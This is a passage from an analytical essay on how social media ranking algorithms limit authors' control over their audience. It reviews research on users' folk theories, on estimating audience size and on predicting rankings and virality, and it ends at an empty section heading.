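People can predict the behaviour of many machines they don't understand. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls anyone can use without knowing thermodynamics. Most people could guess which posts a large language model would label as political, although the model has billions of parameters. The researchers theorise, with support from an experiment on feed rankings, that people can predict a complex algorithm if it tracks a concept they recognise, if that concept is a single idea, and if the algorithm applies it much as they would.

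If Popowski and colleagues are right, opacity alone doesn't establish premise 2. A machine-learning system could be completely opaque in the sense Burrell describes even if anyone could guess its results. Someone defending the argument therefore has to show that real feeds are unpredictable.

There are good reasons to expect that they are, though only a test of authors' predictions can confirm it. X's score combines about sixty predicted actions, from liking a post to reporting it, and it is hard to think of one everyday idea that covers them all. "Engaging" comes closest, but the nurse would need to know what engages each viewer. She is also trying to guess the results of thousands of personal rankings, whereas a refrigerator's owner has one dial and one compartment.

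### When publishing the code doesn't help

X has published its code and weights, but the nurse still can't tell whether her manager will see the photo. A sceptic could conclude that opacity was never the cause of her lack of control, because removing some of it should have given authors some control back.

But publication removed only part of the secrecy, and X couldn't release viewers' histories without exposing what they had read and liked. The nurse also lacks some information that nobody has. An old classmate may get stuck on a train tonight and scroll for an hour, and the nurse couldn't foresee that however open X was. Critics shouldn't count this kind of uncertainty as part of the harm of opacity.

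So premise 2 still holds, but the usual remedy of publishing the code looks weaker. The nurse might get more help from seeing an estimate of her likely audience before she posts than from code she'll never read. Bucher also doubts that anyone needs to see all of a system's workings, because knowing its main principles is enough to criticise it. That is probably right about criticism, but someone deciding whether to post a particular photo needs to know more than the principles.

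### The comparison with older feeds

The word "reduces" implies that users once had more control, and the evidence from older feeds is mixed. Marwick and boyd's respondents used Twitter before it ranked posts, but they still didn't know who was reading them and couldn't have foreseen how far a tweet would travel. Narayanan ran two simulations of a post spreading through a network in which every user had the same fixed probability of resharing it. By chance alone, the post reached far more people in one run than in the other and spread through a different part of the network.

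Research on real tweets supports the same conclusion. In a 2016 study that Narayanan describes, the best model explained no more than half of the variation in retweet counts. It was hardly better than a model that ignored the tweets' content and used only facts about the author, such as follower count and past performance. Those facts barely change from one tweet to the next, so an author couldn't use them to predict which tweet would be widely retweeted.

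Authors could still use them to judge roughly what to expect, however, and a recommendation-driven feed makes them less useful. Older feeds also differed, because only those without resharing kept a post within the follower list. The argument that ranking took control away from users is therefore convincing when critics compare today's feeds with a follower-only feed, but much weaker when they compare them with the Twitter of 2012, so critics should specify which earlier feed they mean.

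### Secrecy as a defence against spam

Platforms have a serious reason for keeping some details secret. If X published the exact cutoff at which it treats an account as a spammer, spammers would stay just below it, and X left several such cutoffs out of its August release. Telling users that they have been penalised can also be risky. Brown generally opposes hidden moderation, but thinks that if a 40-year-old man keeps sending friend requests to 14-year-olds, the platform shouldn't let him know it has penalised him.

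Keeping spam and abuse down might justify a loss of user control, but that does not contradict the argument's premises. It also justifies less secrecy than companies tend to maintain. A platform can hide how it detects spam and still tell a nurse that it has limited her post. However, a spammer who received the same notice could keep changing a post until the notice stopped appearing. A platform might prevent this by notifying only long-established accounts, but new users would then not be told when their posts were limited.

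Secrecy also works badly against people who have the resources to experiment. By 2012, when outsiders knew only three of the factors in Facebook's EdgeRank formula, Bucher found an industry selling "News Feed Optimization". Companies in that industry and in online commerce made up nearly all of the first twenty Google results for EdgeRank. A marketing firm can test fifty versions of a post on fifty accounts, while the nurse has one account and one photo. Keeping the rules secret may therefore widen the gap in control between them.

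Companies rarely document how much protection secrecy provides. X or outside researchers could estimate it by comparing the amount of successful spam before and after X's August release.

### Reach that authors never had

Defenders of ranking can also point to the larger audiences it can give authors. A ranking system might show the nurse's photo to 40,000 people, although she has only 200 followers. Resharing rarely spread anyone's posts that widely. In one large set of tweets that Narayanan cites, fewer than 1 in 100,000 received 1,000 retweets. If an unknown author mainly wants to be read by strangers, it seems odd to say that ranking has reduced their agency.

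The gain is real, but most of it comes from a few posts. In the 2022 figures that Narayanan uses, the top fifth of an account's videos received 76% of its views on TikTok and 73% on YouTube. The gain may be well worth having, but an author who can't tell which videos will be in that top fifth doesn't control which ones get the views.

Whether more reach makes up for less control depends on what the person posting wants. A singer looking for listeners may gladly accept that trade, but a woman trying to keep hostile men away from her photos may fear the extra reach. A platform that applies the same ranking to both decides for her whether to make the trade.

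### What would test the premises

Premise 3 is a claim about what control means, so surveys can't settle it and people have to test it with examples like the shower and the friends-only photo.

Supporting premise 1 requires records of who saw particular posts and how each viewer came to see them. Platform-wide figures, such as the share of time people spend on recommended videos, show that ranking matters but not how much of an author's audience came from it.

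The argument depends mostly on premise 2. The best evidence for it would come from asking authors, before they post, who they expect to see the post and how a different caption or hashtag would change that. Researchers would then publish versions that differ only in that caption or hashtag and check who saw each one. View counts wouldn't be enough, because two captions can reach the same number of people but entirely different ones. Interviews and surveys can show how much control authors feel they have, but authors may predict their audience better or worse than that feeling suggests.

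To show that ranking has *reduced* control, researchers would have to repeat the test with the same authors while their potential viewers used a time-ordered feed. To support the claim about marginalised groups, they would need figures for each group on how often platforms limit posts and how often recommended viewers are harassers.

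## What users believe about the algorithm

People who can't see why a post did well or badly still have to decide what to post next, and most of them guess. A nurse whose complaint reached few people may conclude that the system shows complaints to fewer people, or that she posted too late in the day. Researchers call such a guess a folk theory, which is an informal explanation of what a technical system does that a person also uses to decide how to behave towards it.

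A folk theory can be useful even when it is wrong. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"* describes a 1986 study of home heating. Some people in the study correctly thought of the thermostat as a switch that turns the heat on and off to hold a temperature. Others wrongly thought it worked like a tap, letting out more heat the further they turned it, but in some cases they used less energy.

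### From an odd result to an explanation

A folk theory usually starts with a surprise. One student who had recently moved from India to the United States posted photos on Instagram to show friends at home what life was like there, but the photos got little attention. While looking up a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the search results seemed to depend on hashtags. The student concluded that hashtags largely determine who sees a post, started adding them, and got more responses, including from the friends back home. If responses had dropped again, the student would have had a reason to revise the theory.

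*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) calls the student's theory "good enough" because it served its purpose, whether or not it was technically correct. The student had no way to check it, though, because the reach of posts varies so much that a few weeks of high reach can follow almost any change.

DeVito and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around an American university about the platform each of them posted to most. The researchers used a separate card to record each factor that a participant thought might affect who saw their posts, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose an audience. They then added cards with factors from earlier research, such as location or celebrity status, and asked the participant to adjust the arrangement.

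About 25 of the 28 participants relied on what they had seen on the platform. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the location card because American friends' posts didn't appear above posts from home. Another participant had noticed a button for hiding similar content and reasoned that Facebook must analyse what posts are about. Half also used outside sources, mainly friends, partners and news articles. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments mattered, and became sure after a partner agreed. The partner had got the idea from a Reddit post.

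People who relied only on the platform all scored above the group's average on a test of internet skills, and people who relied only on outside sources all scored below it. The second result is only tentative because it is based on about three people.

The researchers judged 17 of the 28 theories to be flexible and eight to be rigid, and couldn't classify the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20% of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing the new cards. Another rejected every new card. Some of this flexibility may come from the exercise, since a person given a card marked "location" by a researcher may assume that location affects the feed. People with rigid theories tended to rely on their own observations of the platform and took little input from others.

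### People who didn't know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues reported in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015) that most of the Facebook users they interviewed did not suspect that a system ranked the posts in their feed. They recruited 40 people around Champaign, Illinois, roughly matching the US population in gender, age, race and income. They asked each person to imagine that a friend had shared a public story and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five people, or 62.5%, thought it definitely would. If they missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

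The researchers then showed participants FeedVis, an application that put two columns side by side. One contained everything the participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other only what Facebook had placed in their feed. Many people were astonished by the length of the first column, and one compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'".

Some participants had been drawing conclusions about their friends from the second column. Seven had assumed that friends who never appeared didn't post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook. Others, including the participant whose remark about not being "that close" became the paper's title, believed a friend had chosen not to share things with them.

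A low ranking can therefore harm an author's relationships as well as reduce her views. The nurse's old classmate might decide that she has stopped posting or is excluding him, and she wouldn't think to correct him because she doesn't know he missed anything.

The 15 people who knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others, seven had reasoned that Facebook carried too much material to show it all, and some had done both. Only three mentioned learning of it from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. They said that Facebook shows page managers how many people each post reached, and that uneven numbers for their own posts had led them to suspect that something was choosing the audience.

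Participants who knew that Facebook filtered their feeds visited the site about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. The groups didn't differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had, or how much Facebook left out of their feeds. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people don't discover the filter just by seeing a filtered feed, and that they have to engage with the site actively. The comparison can't show whether activity led to awareness or awareness led to activity. All 15 aware participants had tried to adjust their feeds, but people who already know about the filter have more reason to look for the settings.

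### Ten theories about one feed

Eslami and colleagues also asked participants to explain the patterns they saw in FeedVis. They reported the answers in a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), which describes ten folk theories. The two papers seem to share the same 40 participants, so they count as one sample.

The table applies seven of the theories to the nurse's photo. The participants came up with the theories, but the last column is only an illustration.

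| Theory | What people believed | What would follow for the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | People see more from those they interact with | Her sister sees it, and a silent classmate may not |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people | Early likes widen its audience |
| Format | Some kinds of post travel further, and text may beat photos | The complaint would have done better without the coffee |
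| Original content | A person's own photo travels further than a reshared one | It has an advantage, because she took it |
| Narcissus | People see more from those who resemble them | Friends who are nurses are more likely to see it |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra exposure | Someone she added last week probably sees it |
| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts by chance | She can't predict who sees it |

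The other three theories were that people's own settings shape their feeds (the "control panel" theory), that friends who post constantly crowd out quieter ones, and that Facebook is an all-seeing power nobody can understand, a theory the researchers named the Eye of Providence.

These theories lead to different choices. The nurse should drop the photo if the format theory is right, but the photo helps her if the original-content theory is right. She could also be right about one platform and wrong about another. The popularity theory, for example, fits Reels better than it fits X, because a post's total likes are among the signals on Reels, while the score on X uses each viewer's predicted chance of liking the post.

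When the researchers gave participants tasks that involved changing what appeared in their own feeds, people drew on only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. One woman, who wanted to see a story by her cousin, said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" The theories about popularity, format and original content are about choices an author makes, so they might have come up more if the researchers had asked how to get a post in front of someone else.

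In a 2015 survey, Rader and Gray asked Facebook users whether the feed showed every post by their friends, and analysed their written explanations. Users gave a wide range of causes. Rader and Gray also pointed out a feedback loop in which people act on what they believe about the feed and the system uses those actions as input, so beliefs held by enough people could change how the system behaves.

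Some beliefs are more like attitudes than explanations. For *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), French and Hancock asked 3,375 people for metaphors that captured how they understood Facebook's News Feed and Twitter. They then surveyed 1,547 people and sorted the metaphors into groups using factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together. A third survey, of 1,597 people, confirmed the grouping. The groups reflected four broad views of the feed: a rational assistant, an unwanted observer, a transparent platform, and a corporate black box.

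These samples are many times larger than those in the interview studies, and the repeat survey makes it less likely that the four groups arose by chance. But the surveys provide less detail than the interviews. Knowing that someone regards Facebook as an unwanted observer, for example, isn't enough to tell whether they think a photo will reach their boss.

### Showing people what the feed leaves out

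Software designers call visible hints about what an automated system is doing "seams". FeedVis had many of them. It marked every story that Facebook had held back and sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the feed. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports that FeedVis users quickly developed theories of how the feed worked and made plans based on them.

That result is promising for interface design, but everyone in the study used FeedVis, and no comparison group spent the same time talking about Facebook without it. The laboratory sessions lasted one to three hours. The hints also showed which stories were missing but not why, so people could form a theory quickly and still be wrong.

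In the 2015 paper, 19 participants were at first dissatisfied or even angry about the missing stories. When the researchers let participants rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17% of the individual posts. More than half came to appreciate the filter. Many of the missing stories were exchanges between their friends, such as birthday greetings, that had nothing to do with them.

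Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered an email. About 25 of them had changed how they used Facebook, and 24 were as satisfied with the feed as before or more so. One had quit the site because it felt like "being lied to". Eslami and colleagues say that awareness of the algorithm strengthened people's overall feelings of control. These are self-reports from people who chose to reply, and people can feel in control without being able to bring about a result.

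FeedVis would be hard to copy for TikTok. It worked because an unfiltered Facebook feed was clearly everything a person's friends had posted. A recommendation-driven platform chooses from millions of videos by strangers, and nobody could scroll through all the ones they weren't shown. FeedVis was also a tool for viewers. A version for people who post would show the nurse which of her followers had received her photo, and those followers might not want her to know.

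### When the platform changes

Users' theories also go out of date. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted woman who uses Facebook to get support from the local queer community and to keep in touch with intolerant relatives. She believes that Facebook shows posts to people who seem interested in the subject, so she fills her queer posts with keywords that her family would never care about. This works for a month, then stops working when Facebook changes something.

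DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ people in the United States for seven weeks in the summer of 2019, leaving out influencers and other professionals. Participants received a new task each week through a private Facebook group. One task was to draw how a platform gets their posts to viewers, and another was to list every change they had noticed in four years. Each participant then did an interview.

All 25 participants knew that an automated system was at work, but their theories varied in detail. DeVito sorts these theories into four levels. The simplest is *basic awareness*, in which a person knows only that a system does something. One participant at this level labelled it "internet magic" in a drawing. People at the *causal powers* level credit the system with a specific effect, such as choosing which posts a friend sees. People with *mechanistic fragments* can list several factors that the system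 weighs, such as likes, timing and closeness. People with *mechanistic ordering* also think they know how the factors fit together. For example, they might believe that Facebook first narrows the choice to close friends and then ranks those friends' posts by past comments.

All but three participants had noticed changes in how a ranking or filtering system behaved, though they often described these changes without mentioning an algorithm. One had realised that an old tweet could reappear at the top of people's timelines, so the time of posting no longer indicated who would see it. Participants spotted redesigned menus and new buttons more easily, and tended to confuse them with changes to ranking.

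DeVito deliberately counted any change that participants perceived, whether or not it had happened, because people adapt to what they believe. That makes sense in a study of beliefs, but it also means that a run of bad luck can lead people to revise their theories. If three of the nurse's posts do poorly, she may replace a sound theory with a worse one, although nothing about the platform has changed.

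People with simpler theories mostly watched and waited, asked a friend, or experimented a little. Two of them limited this to about an hour. People who thought in terms of specific factors sought information more widely and tested more. One participant enlisted nine friends to test whether Facebook treated its reaction buttons differently. Of the ten people, three pressed only "like" on posts from an agreed set of friends, pages and groups, three pressed only "love", three reacted naturally and one didn't react at all. They tracked how often those sources appeared in their feeds and concluded that "love" had the stronger effect. With at most three people in each group, whose feeds would have differed anyway, chance could easily have produced the same result. The test also covered only what the ten people saw, which is much easier to record than who saw their posts.

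Participants regarded all this as work. Whether they did it depended partly on what DeVito calls platform spirit, a user's sense of what a platform is for and whether it still serves that purpose. When a change fit that purpose, people generally tried to adapt. When it didn't, most cut back or left, as one participant did after Tumblr banned adult content. A few people who were strongly attached to a platform stayed and tried to game it.

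DeVito argues for teaching people to think in terms of factors, because participants who already did so were, by their own account, largely successful in adapting. But those participants also seem to have cared more about understanding platforms to begin with, so the study can't show that teaching other people to think this way would get them the same results.

### Beliefs about whose posts the system holds back

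The theories in the 2016 paper are mostly about posts and friendships. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), Karizat and colleagues studied TikTok users who believed that the system also sorts people by social identity. They called this the identity strainer theory because the system supposedly lets some identities through and holds others back. They call the advantage of people whose identities pass through easily "algorithmic privilege".

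Users' beliefs about an algorithm can affect how it behaves. People act on their perceptions, and algorithms change with the data those actions supply (Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2022). Karizat and colleagues call this co-production. Suppose disabled users decide that TikTok hides videos about disability, and stop making or watching them. The system then has fewer reactions to learn from and may recommend such videos less, which would look the same as the suppression they suspected. If they instead made a point of liking and sharing the videos, the system might recommend them more.

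Later studies also examine what kinds of posts get through. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), based on interviews with 19 Latinx TikTok users and a survey of 59, found that people worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, but violent or stereotyped videos kept interrupting them. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), a study of Black femme creators on TikTok, extends the strainer theory with sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea of "controlling narratives", which confine Black women to a few familiar roles. A creator may therefore get plenty of views and still object to how the system treats her if it favours videos in which she fits a stereotype.

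These studies record how users perceive TikTok's treatment of them, which view counts would not show. They can't establish that the system uses identity to rank posts.

### Newer theories from Instagram users

By 2025, researchers were finding beliefs that had been less prominent in the Facebook studies. For *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, Prenga and Horneber (2025) interviewed 20 active Instagram users of different ages and nationalities. They started from five theories that Ytre-Arne and Moe identified in 2020, in which people regard algorithms as confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative. They found all five among these users, along with three more.

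Users with a *controllable* theory think they can steer their algorithm. Those with a *representative* theory think a feed reflects its owner's interests and identity, so they can get to know someone by looking at that person's recommendations. Those with an *influential* theory think the algorithm shapes what people think and do. Someone could easily hold all three, training a feed on purpose while worrying about its effect on them.

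A study published in 2026 also centred on Instagram. The researcher interviewed 30 urban Indians between May and August 2024 and avoided the word "algorithm" until the final questions, but most participants brought it up themselves. They believed their own activity shaped their feeds, and some thought friends' activity did too. Many were convinced Google searches influenced Instagram, and some suspected it drew on their private WhatsApp messages or listened to their conversations.

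One participant, called Ruchi in the study, had noticed other people's searches influencing her feed and feared that her own searches would show up in their feeds. Her belief was about who could see what she looked up, rather than who could see her posts.

The researcher links the belief in friends' influence to the importance of interdependence in Indian culture. Culture may partly explain the belief, but the study had no comparison group from another country, and recommendation systems do use other people's behaviour. The participants were also mostly upper-middle-class, and 24 of them lived in Delhi. Several contrasted themselves with "the masses", who they assumed had never heard of algorithms, so some may have wanted to sound knowledgeable.

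Most of the Indian participants thought users and platforms share control. Like the controllable theory, this belief is about what people see. A man who has trained Instagram to show him only cricket has good reason to feel in control of his feed, but he has learned little about who will see the photos he posts.

### What a small sample can show

Interviews with 20 or 40 people are a good way to discover that a belief exists and how someone came to hold it. Researchers writing a questionnaire wouldn't have thought to list "my friend must have deactivated her account" as a reason for missing posts.

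Small studies are a poor way to measure how common a belief is. If one user in ten holds a certain theory, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen users will hold it (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). In the study by Eslami and colleagues, 62.5% of the 40 participants didn't know about the filter. Even if the participants had been drawn at random, the share among all Facebook users could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 76%. The study used quotas and recruited in one area, so the true uncertainty is greater.

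Comparing samples over time is even riskier. All 25 of DeVito's participants in 2019 knew about ranking, but they were LGBTQ+ people who had volunteered for seven weeks of tasks about social media, so they may be weak evidence of how awareness had changed since 2015.

### How many people know about ranking now

In a Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they didn't understand why certain posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. Among users aged 18 to 29, 59% felt they had a good understanding, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. When asked how much control ordinary users had over what appeared, 14% said a lot and 28% said none. The survey ran from 29 May to 11 June 2018, according to Fortune (2018), so the figures are dated. The figures on understanding also measure users' confidence, since someone can know that Facebook filters posts and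 still say they don't understand how.

More recent surveys suggest that awareness is growing but uneven. In the UK, Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* found that more adults knew about recommendation algorithms than a year earlier. The consumer group Euroconsumers ran a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, which the Lisbon Council summarises in *Attitudes towards social media algorithms*. In that survey, 50% saw algorithms as useful for saving time and finding relevant content, but 42% said they didn't notice algorithms shaping their feeds. Some of that 42% may know about ranking but forget it while they scroll.

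Heavy use no longer seems to reliably make people aware of the algorithm. In the 2015 study, everyone who opened Facebook more than 20 times a day knew about the filter. But *When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) found that young adults who were frequent users of social media tended to know less about algorithms. The two studies measured knowledge differently, and the 2015 study covered only Facebook. Changes in feeds might also explain the difference. Facebook users in 2015 could spot the filter by noticing that a friend's posts were missing, while someone watching videos by strangers doesn't know who else could have appeared.

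Chung's participants said they had learned little about social media algorithms at secondary school. Chung doubts that knowledge alone would lead them to engage more constructively online.

All of these figures are about the feed a person reads. People can know that software picks the videos they watch and still imagine their followers as the audience when they post one.

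## How accurately people predict rankings and audiences

Knowing that a ranking system exists doesn't make an author good at predicting it. Accuracy depends on whether the author is predicting which of two posts will rank higher, how many people saw a post, or whether a post will spread. Some people can predict the order of posts almost perfectly, but they may still misjudge how many people see them.

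### Which of two posts ranks higher

Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and gave each of them one of 25 ranking algorithms to work out, or about 50 people per algorithm. The algorithms ranked only political posts, taken from the home feeds of Twitter/X users.

Participants first studied a ranked feed for at least a minute, with no explanation of its order. The feed began with 12 posts, six that the algorithm ranked very high and six very low, and participants could add more. They then saw pairs of new posts and chose the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. After ten practice pairs with feedback, they judged 30 pairs without feedback. Random guessing would get 50% of these right, and participants earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond the fifteenth.

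The researchers predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met all three conditions introduced earlier. It had to use a concept familiar enough to come to mind when people looked at the feed (*available*), the concept had to form a single idea (*compact*), and the algorithm had to apply it the way the person would (*aligned*).

The table shows one algorithm that meets all three conditions and three that each fail one.

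| Algorithm ranks posts by | Familiar | Single idea | Applied as a person would | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 79.6% |
| Number of first-person pronouns | No | Yes | Yes | About 60% or less |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Yes | No | Yes | About 60% or less |
| How caring the post is | Yes | Yes | No | About 60% or less |

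People know what a viciously abusive post looks like, and the software that scored toxicity was mostly accurate. Few people think of counting "I" and "me". Likes, retweets and views appear on every post, but people have no name for what the formula in the third row measures. Caring is a familiar idea, but the model that rated it made too many mistakes on political posts.

Participants chose correctly 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other 20. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the others. Meeting only one or two conditions gave no statistically significant advantage.

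Participants' main difficulty was finding the rule rather than applying it. Those who described it completely correctly got 97.5% of the pairs right, but only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the real rule fully or closely. Of those 133, 125 had an algorithm that met all three conditions.

In an earlier version of the experiment, people did better than the theory predicted with an algorithm that divided likes by views. Many had relied on other patterns in the posts that happened to give similar answers, and their accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those patterns. The researchers left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because they weren't sure whether a ratio of two numbers counts as a single idea.

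That was a reasonable choice, but it removed a borderline case, and the researchers also used their own judgement to decide which conditions each algorithm met. The large gap in accuracy is good evidence that the three conditions matter in combination, but weaker evidence that an algorithm becomes unpredictable as soon as it fails one of them.

### Why a word count can be harder to predict than a language model

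One algorithm in the experiment ranked posts by how many first-person pronouns they contained, which anyone could count by hand. Another ranked them by writing quality, as judged by GPT-4o, a large language model whose calculations nobody could follow by hand. People predicted the GPT-4o ranking far better than the pronoun ranking.

Most people have learned to recognise good writing, so they can reach the same result as the model by a different method. The pronoun count is simple once someone points it out, but a reader who is thinking about a post's politics has no reason to notice its pronouns.

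When participants couldn't see a pattern, they often relied on what they already believed about social media. Among those whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and other engagement, 44% thought engagement played a part. Participants also commonly added factors after a wrong answer without saying how they fitted together. One ended up with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a theory is hard to disprove, because some combination of those factors will fit almost any ranking, and hard to use for choosing between two posts.

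People could also predict rankings well with the wrong theory. One participant put shorter posts first and got 87% right, although the algorithm ranked posts by the formula with likes, retweets and views. In this set of posts, length happened to correlate with that formula's scores.

### From the experiment to a real feed

All 25 algorithms ranked posts in the same order for everyone, unlike a commercial feed. Popowski and colleagues think that personalised feeds might still be predictable to their readers, who can use the rule "it picks what I like". That rule is much less useful to the nurse, who doesn't know what each of her possible viewers likes.

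The pairs were also unusually easy to judge, because one post always came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. Participants never had to make a fine distinction, such as between the posts ranked 35th and 36th. On X, which shows 35 posts at a time, that difference might keep the nurse's photo out of a viewer's feed.

Participants had other advantages. They saw low-ranked posts, which a real feed leaves out, they got immediate feedback on their practice answers, and the algorithm never changed. Because the posts were all about politics, differences in toxicity or writing quality probably stood out more than they would among recipes, holiday photos and football clips.

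The researchers used few algorithms that platforms run. They expect many commercial algorithms to be hard to predict because those algorithms don't form a single idea. This is a plausible application of the theory, but the experiment didn't test it.

An author who correctly predicted how her post would rank still wouldn't know who her audience was. The nurse might rightly guess that a caption about her ward will outrank one about coffee in most feeds, but have no idea whether forty people or four thousand will see it.

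### How many people saw a post

The best-known evidence on audience size is *Quantifying the Invisible Audience in Social Networks* (Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues, 2013), which compared Facebook users' guesses about how many people saw their posts with the company's logs. Facebook counted a friend as having seen a post if it stayed on that friend's screen for at least 900 milliseconds.

One survey sent 589 people to their most recent post that was at least two days old and asked how many people had seen it. The median guess was 20, and the median audience was 78. The typical person guessed 27% of the true number. Another survey asked 542 people how many people usually saw what they shared. Their median guess was 50, while a median of 180 friends had seen at least one of their posts in the previous month.

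People also had little sense of whether their own audience was large or small. Their guesses accounted for 4% of the variation in audience size (R² = 0.04, where 0 means no better than guessing the average every time and 1 means always exactly right).

About a fifth of respondents based their estimates on likes and comments, including one who multiplied the number of likes by four. Others took a fraction of their friend count or thought about who might be online, and nearly a quarter said they had simply guessed. None of the methods was more accurate than guessing.

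Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether users could have guessed much better from the information on the screen. They used a month of logs from about 220,000 American users, all of whom shared with friends only. Friend count alone predicted the share of friends who saw a post with an R² of 0.12. Likes and comments gave an R² of 0.13, and all of these together gave 0.27.

A lack of reactions was an especially poor guide to audience size. A typical post with no likes or comments still reached 28.9% of the poster's friends, but the middle 90% of such posts ranged from 1.9% to 55.2%. For someone with 200 friends whose post gets no response, the best guess is that about 58 of them saw it, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 110.

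Users underestimated their audiences by about a factor of four on average, and nothing on the screen let them predict how audience size varied from post to post. Facebook could have corrected much of the underestimate by telling users that a typical post reached about a third of their friends, though they would still have misjudged individual posts. A simple formula based on friend count was off by 8% of the friend list on average, or 16 people for someone with 200 friends.

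The researchers suggest that people may find it more comfortable to believe that few friends saw a post than that many saw it and didn't respond. People may also picture the friends who post and comment a lot, and forget the ones who only read. The study didn't test either explanation.

Almost half of those asked about a specific post wanted a larger audience and only 3% wanted a smaller one, so for most of them the true figure would have been welcome or harmless. But underestimating the audience is a risk for someone who hopes only a small group will see a post.

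The study measured only the size of the audience, and the researchers say they don't know whether users can accurately estimate which individuals will see a post, as the nurse wants to do with her manager. The participants were also active Facebook users, and the logs covered posts that only friends could see, so the audience could be no larger than the poster's friend list. A public post on a recommendation-driven platform has no such limit. People there might underestimate by more, or they might overestimate because they have heard many stories about posts going viral.

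No one seems to have run a replication that would settle this. *Understanding Feedback Expectations on Facebook* (Grinberg, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2017) also combined surveys with Facebook's logs, but its surveys covered the likes and comments people expected, not how many people they thought would see a post. *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2022), a paper about birthday posts on Twitter, still relied on the 27% figure to argue that people struggle to understand their reach. That figure describes Facebook in 2012, and it would be a mistake to apply it to TikTok or Instagram Reels.

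### What creator statistics show and leave out

Many authors no longer have to guess how many views a post received. X displays a view count on posts, and Instagram and TikTok give creators more detailed statistics, which typically separate followers from other viewers and break the audience down by age, gender and location. TikTok also reports how much of a video's traffic came from the For You page and from other sources, such as search or the author's profile.

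Users who check these figures can learn how many people their posts usually reach, and so avoid the large underestimates that Bernstein and colleagues found. They can also see when a post has spread well beyond their followers.

Suppose the nurse's photo has 5,000 views, 90% of them from people who don't follow her and 30% from her own city. She can work out that about 1,500 views came from people nearby, but not whether any of those came from her manager. The same person may also watch a video more than once, so a post can have more views than viewers.

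The statistics for ordinary posts generally don't name the viewers, although Instagram lists them for stories, which disappear after a day. The statistics also don't show which followers the system didn't show the post to, or why it chose the people it did. They become available only after people have seen the post.

Platforms have a good reason to leave out viewers' names. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an old classmate who sees the nurse's complaint may prefer to say nothing, and he can do that politely only if she doesn't know he saw it. When Friendster, an early social network, let users see who had looked at their profiles, some felt uncomfortable and said they would look at fewer profiles.

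### Whether a post will spread

Statistics about old posts help an author predict how a new one will do only if similar posts do similarly well. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how far that holds for songs in an experiment often called Music Lab. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

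Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads measured each song's appeal when people chose independently. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. These counts started at zero and included only downloads from the participant's own world.

The same songs did not win in all eight worlds, so appeal alone did not determine success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If a few early visitors happened to download a song in one world, it looked popular to later visitors there, but not in worlds where it had no such start.

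Different groups of people will always choose somewhat differently. To measure how much of the variation came from this alone, the researchers repeatedly split the independent participants into two random halves and compared the results. Songs' shares of the downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between those halves, so seeing other people's choices had made success less predictable.

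In one version of the experiment, the site showed the songs in a grid in random order. In another, it listed them from most to least downloaded, much like a feed ranked by popularity. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the ranked list.

The songs' success was unpredictable even though participants could see the download counts and the ranked list followed a rule that anyone could understand. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not have removed this uncertainty. The experiment shows that a fully open process can still have results that nobody can foresee, although real feeds differ in many ways and most of the participants came from a website for teenagers.

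A 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false counts on 12,207 people by inverting the songs' popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. The false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the inverted ranking as a whole did not.

A platform's choice of ranking rule affects how much its authors' reach depends on luck, whether or not the platform publishes the rule. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, where users reacted to posts at random, ranking by popularity concentrated attention on a few lucky posts, while collaborative filtering kept nearly all current posts in circulation.

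### How much a perfect forecaster could know

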